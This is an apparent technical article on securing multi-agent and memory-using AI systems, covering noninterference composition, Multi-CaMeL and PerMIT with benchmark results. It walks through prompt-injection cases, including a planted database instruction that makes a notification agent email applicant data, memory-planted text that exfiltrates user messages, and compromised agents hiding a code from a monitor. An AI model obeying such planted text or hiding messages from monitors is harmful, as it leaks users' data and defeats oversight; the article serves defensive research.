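Mirage adds the delay only after users have tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text, as someone guessing a secret would have to. In tests on three models, it cut the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing. Yan and Zhang also prove a bound on the attacker's remaining advantage, based on how closely the delayed times match genuine ones. The bound doesn't cover the first few guesses, which Mirage answers at full speed. Yan and Zhang set the number of undelayed guesses below what they calculate an attacker needs to recover a secret reliably.

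Some services run models on hardware that encrypts memory so that even the operator can't read a customer's prompt. But the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, looks up each piece in memory, and the pattern of these accesses can still reveal the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) hides that pattern but makes the tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Tokenizing normally takes about 7% of the time before the first token, so if nothing else changed, the first token would take roughly 2.3 times as long to arrive.

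## Several agents and stored memory

Many products use several agents that pass work to one another, and agents often save notes that they read again weeks later. McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure, so proving each agent secure separately may not be enough.

### Two secure components that leak together

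McCullough later worked on a report for the US Air Force that contains a small example (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, 1996). Components A and B each count the secret messages they send and receive. Either component may send extra secret messages at any time until A sends B a public "stop" signal. Each component then announces publicly whether its count was odd or even.

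On its own, each component satisfies generalized noninterference, which means that any secret inputs are compatible with anything the low observer might see. If A has received one secret message, it may announce "odd", or it may send one more and announce "even". The same is true of B, so neither announcement alone reveals anything about the secret inputs.

When the two are connected, each sends its secret messages only to the other, but both can still receive secret messages from outside. A message between them adds one to both counts, while a message from outside adds one to only the receiver's count.

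| Secret messages from outside | Messages between A and B | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | even | even |
| none | 1 | odd | odd |
| one, to A | 0 | odd | even |
| one, to A | 1 | even | odd |

If the announcements differ, the observer knows that at least one secret message came from outside. Each component was secure only because it could send an extra message to change its own count. Once the components are connected, that message also changes the other component's count. Brackin and colleagues use the example against a related property, and UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) uses essentially the same pair of components against generalized noninterference.

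### Properties that survive connection

McLean reports that McCullough rejected generalized noninterference for this reason and replaced it with a stronger property, restrictiveness. In Brackin and colleagues' version, a component is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

- It accepts every possible input in every state.
- If two states look the same to the low observer and receive inputs that look the same, the resulting states look the same. A high input alone must therefore leave the low view of the state unchanged.
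- If one of two such states can produce certain outputs, the other can produce outputs that look the same, and the states afterwards also look the same.

B isn't restrictive because a secret message can arrive just before "stop" and change B's count, leaving B no time to correct it. A is restrictive because it controls when it sends "stop" and can always send another secret message first.

Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive components gives a restrictive system. Suppose two states of the combined system look the same, and component A produces an output in one of them. The third condition ensures that A can produce a matching output in the other. That output is an input to component B, and the second condition ensures that B reacts to it in a way that looks the same.

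For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and ordinary noninterference are the same property, so connecting these machines preserves noninterference. The condition about accepting every input is essential, as another UC Davis example shows. Two low programs each try to send two messages to a high program and then write a public digit, 0 for one program and 1 for the other. The buffers hold one message, so each low program can't send its second message until the high program takes its first. The high program reads a secret bit and takes a message only from the program whose digit matches. Only that program can continue, so the public digit equals the secret bit. None of the three programs could leak anything on its own, because the high program has no outputs and the low programs have no inputs.

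Composing systems preserves generalized noninterference if information moves between them in only one direction. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this conjecture of McCullough's in *The composability of non-interference*, and McLean showed that feedback is the general cause of failure. An agent that delegates a task usually creates feedback, because it waits for a reply and then acts on it.

*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) lists other properties that still hold when systems that have them are connected in any way. One is separability, which requires every possible high behaviour to be compatible with every possible low behaviour. But like restrictiveness, these properties concern only which behaviours are possible, so they can miss leaks through differences in how likely those behaviours are.

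### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

Agents can also undermine each other's protection more simply, by dropping labels. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, that a run can be unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid. This happens when a summary or a delegated task loses the origin or purpose of data that a later decision depends on.

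*Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates the problem with three agents, each running CaMeL, which plans before it reads untrusted data. A user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack:

1. The main agent asks a database agent for the applicants' details. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.
2. The main agent's program stores the answer in a variable and has a quarantined model summarise it. Its planner never reads the answer, so its program doesn't change.
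3. The program inserts the summary into a request to a notification agent, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the text.
4. The notification agent treats this request as coming from its user. Its planner reads the planted instruction as part of the request and writes a program that also sends the email.

Each of the three agents satisfies control-flow integrity, meaning its tool calls follow a plan made only from its user's request and other trusted information. The system as a whole doesn't, because one agent's untrusted data becomes another agent's trusted request. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

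They also prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where parents call children as tools. The proof assumes that an agent can return a tool's result to its caller and can use one tool's result in a call to another. Under these assumptions, untrusted data can shape a plan whenever an agent with a tool that returns such data has a child or a parent. The agent can put the data into a child's instructions, or a parent can receive the data and put it into a second request to the same agent.

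### Sending values separately from instructions

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, gives each call between agents two parts. The call to the notification agent would look like this:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the provided summary to Julie via Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The child's planner reads only `message`. Its program can fetch the summary when it runs, but the text never reaches the planner. The parent's interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output. Each variable keeps its labels when it moves to the child, so a policy on the child's email tool can still take into account that the summary came from the database.

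Replacing each call to a child with that child's plan gives one large plan, which depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the plan runs, so Multi-CaMeL doesn't provide noninterference. It also inherits the flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that the four-line program exploits, so an untrusted condition could still affect `message` unnoticed. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through retries.

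The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among two to four agents under a main agent. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded. No agent had policies on its tools, so the results measure only the protection of the plans.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
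| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but nine attacks, and all nine used boundary laundering. The attacks didn't adapt to the defence, so these results are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed against separately protected agents. The three-agent example and the proof are better reasons to carry labels between agents.

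On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because an agent had to fix its plan before seeing any data. In some, a child agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the parent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

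### Memory as a channel between sessions

Stored memory lets one session of an agent affect later ones. Suppose the calendar assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves a note that Ben has a new address. It does nothing else with the email. A week later, Ana asks it to write to Ben, and it uses the address in the note.

A test that compares runs of one session can miss this. On Monday, changing the stranger's email changes no action. The following week, both runs start with the same note, so they send the message to the same address. The specification has to cover the whole sequence. Let *tᵢ* be the trusted inputs in session *i*, *uᵢ* and *u′ᵢ* two versions of the untrusted ones, and act the consequential actions in the last session. For every number of sessions *n*,

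act(*t₁*, …, *tₙ*; *u₁*, …, *uₙ*) = act(*t₁*, …, *tₙ*; *u′₁*, …, *u′ₙ*).

If the agent samples its output, the two sides are probability distributions.

A developer can still prove this one session at a time by treating trusted memory as part of each session's result. If two sessions start with the same trusted memory and receive the same trusted inputs, they must take the same actions and leave the same trusted memory behind. The property then holds for any number of sessions by induction, as in an unwinding proof. In the example, the assistant fails this requirement on Monday unless it labels the note as untrusted.

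Attackers can exploit the delay. In the benchmark Trojan Hippo, an email plants text in an agent's memory that takes effect when the user later mentions a sensitive topic such as health or taxes. The agent then sends the user's message to the attacker. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Trojan Hippo that the attack worked just as well after 100 unrelated sessions.

### What PerMIT's memory interface permits

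PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues developed at AWS, trusts only what the user typed and exact values that someone has confirmed. The main model can use memory only through seven operations:

- `write` stores a value, and `evict` removes one.
- `recall` returns trusted text. For an untrusted value, it returns only a reference.
- `fill` has a quarantined model search untrusted memory, and also returns references.
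- `crystallize` produces a summary in a fixed format, which stays untrusted.
- `display` shows a value to the user, and `confirm` asks for approval.

When Ana asks the assistant to write to Ben, it can find the address with `fill` and pass the reference to the email tool. PerMIT then shows Ana her original request, the exact address and its source. The main model can read confirmed values and change its plan, whereas in CaMeL it has to fix the plan in advance.

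Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this interface. One, Action Integrity, states that the user either typed each argument of a sensitive tool call exactly or confirmed it exactly for that tool. A log of one run is enough to check this.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, *ρ₁* and *ρ₂*, with the same trusted starting point, typed inputs and random draws, but any differences in untrusted content. If DT is everything PerMIT displayed, including the decisions, and Beh is everything the main model did, then

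DT(*ρ₁*) = DT(*ρ₂*) ⟹ Beh(*ρ₁*) = Beh(*ρ₂*).

Untrusted memory can therefore affect the model only through what PerMIT displays. The theorem covers runs of any length, including those where text stays in memory for months before anyone uses it. It does not limit the model's behaviour once the displays differ. If a user confirms a false address, that address becomes trusted.

A confirmation also lasts, and it is tied to a value and a tool but not to the purpose, the date or the other arguments. Suppose Ana confirms the text of her calendar for an email to Ben, and later confirms a stranger's address for a thank-you note. Action Integrity doesn't forbid the agent from then emailing the calendar text to the stranger.

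The proof checker Lean verified both theorems for a single user. The theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored text and displays it faithfully. An older defence in Trojan Hippo shows how code can break such an assumption. It was supposed to block outgoing email after the agent read untrusted text, but its search tool recorded the read in one place and the email tool checked another. With GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two configurations.

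### Tests of PerMIT

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo. They let the agent run, and also tried to pass an address from poisoned memory to the email tool. The table compares PerMIT with an ordinary memory that retrieves relevant passages. Utility is averaged over seven kinds of harmless task. In the last three columns, the agent's own model decides at each confirmation.

| Model | Ordinary memory: attacks | Ordinary memory: utility | PerMIT, approving everything: attacks | PerMIT, model decides: attacks | PerMIT, model decides: utility | Harmless requests rejected |
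|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 13% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 73% | 10% | 0% | 88% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 68% | 10% | 0% | 91% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 14% |

Few attacks succeeded even when PerMIT approved every request, partly because the quarantined model sometimes did not act on the attack. PerMIT also searches memory differently from the ordinary system, so the utility figures don't isolate how much confirmation reduces utility. With 20 attacks per configuration, zero successes are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Nobody has yet searched for attacks designed to fool the model that decides.

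PerMIT can also share memory between users. Once enough of them have confirmed an entry for a tool, later users can rely on it without checking. Jiang and colleagues calculate the risk for an entry that needs ten confirmations when the attacker controls two accounts and each honest reviewer detects poison with probability 0.6. Eight honest reviewers would all have to miss the poison, which has probability 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. If someone disputes the entry, a panel of 31 decides, and it wrongly approves the entry with probability at most about 0.83%. Adding the two probabilities gives a bound of 0.9% per attempt.

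The bound grows with repeated attempts and reaches about 90% for 100 attempts. Mistakes that reviewers share also raise the risk, which is a concern if they all use the same model. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted injections became trusted.

### When only the messages are visible

None of these systems needs access to a model's weights. The Multi-CaMeL tests used commercial models through an outside service, while the researchers controlled the interpreter. But when a company sells the whole agent and runs its loop, tools and memory on its own servers, the customer may see only the messages that go in and out.

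Rules about those messages, such as a list of permitted recipients, still work. Noninterference also works if the customer gives each agent a fixed level. Brackin and colleagues describe a "send up" and "receive down" rule, under which an agent may send only to its own level or higher and receive only from its own level or lower. An agent that follows this rule is restrictive whatever it does internally, so it can safely join other restrictive components.

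For the calendar assistant, one closed agent could read the full calendar and write only to Ana. Another could receive the free slots from a short, verified program and write to her colleagues. To protect integrity, an agent that reads strangers' email could not send anything to an agent that makes payments.

This works only if the customer controls every route between the agents. Two agents that share memory on the seller's servers can exchange data without sending a visible message, and an agent with its own web access can bypass the check. An agent that remembers past sessions must also keep its level in later ones. Secure multi-execution can work too, if the copies don't share memory and the customer controls what each one reads and sends.

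Finer guarantees require access to the interpreter. Multi-CaMeL has to determine whether an instruction depends on a tool's output, which the instruction's wording doesn't show. PerMIT has to control what the main model reads from memory and which values reach its tools. Without that access, the customer has to label everything an agent sends as restrictively as the most restricted data it may have read, in this session or any earlier one.

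A seller could prove that its agent is restrictive, but Mantel notes that sellers are often unwilling to reveal how their components work. Testing can't replace the proof, because finitely many observations can't refute a possibilistic property such as restrictiveness.

Reading the messages more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that hide a code in messages that look ordinary to a monitor. Fixed levels don't depend on detecting the code, because they block every message from the high agent to the low one.
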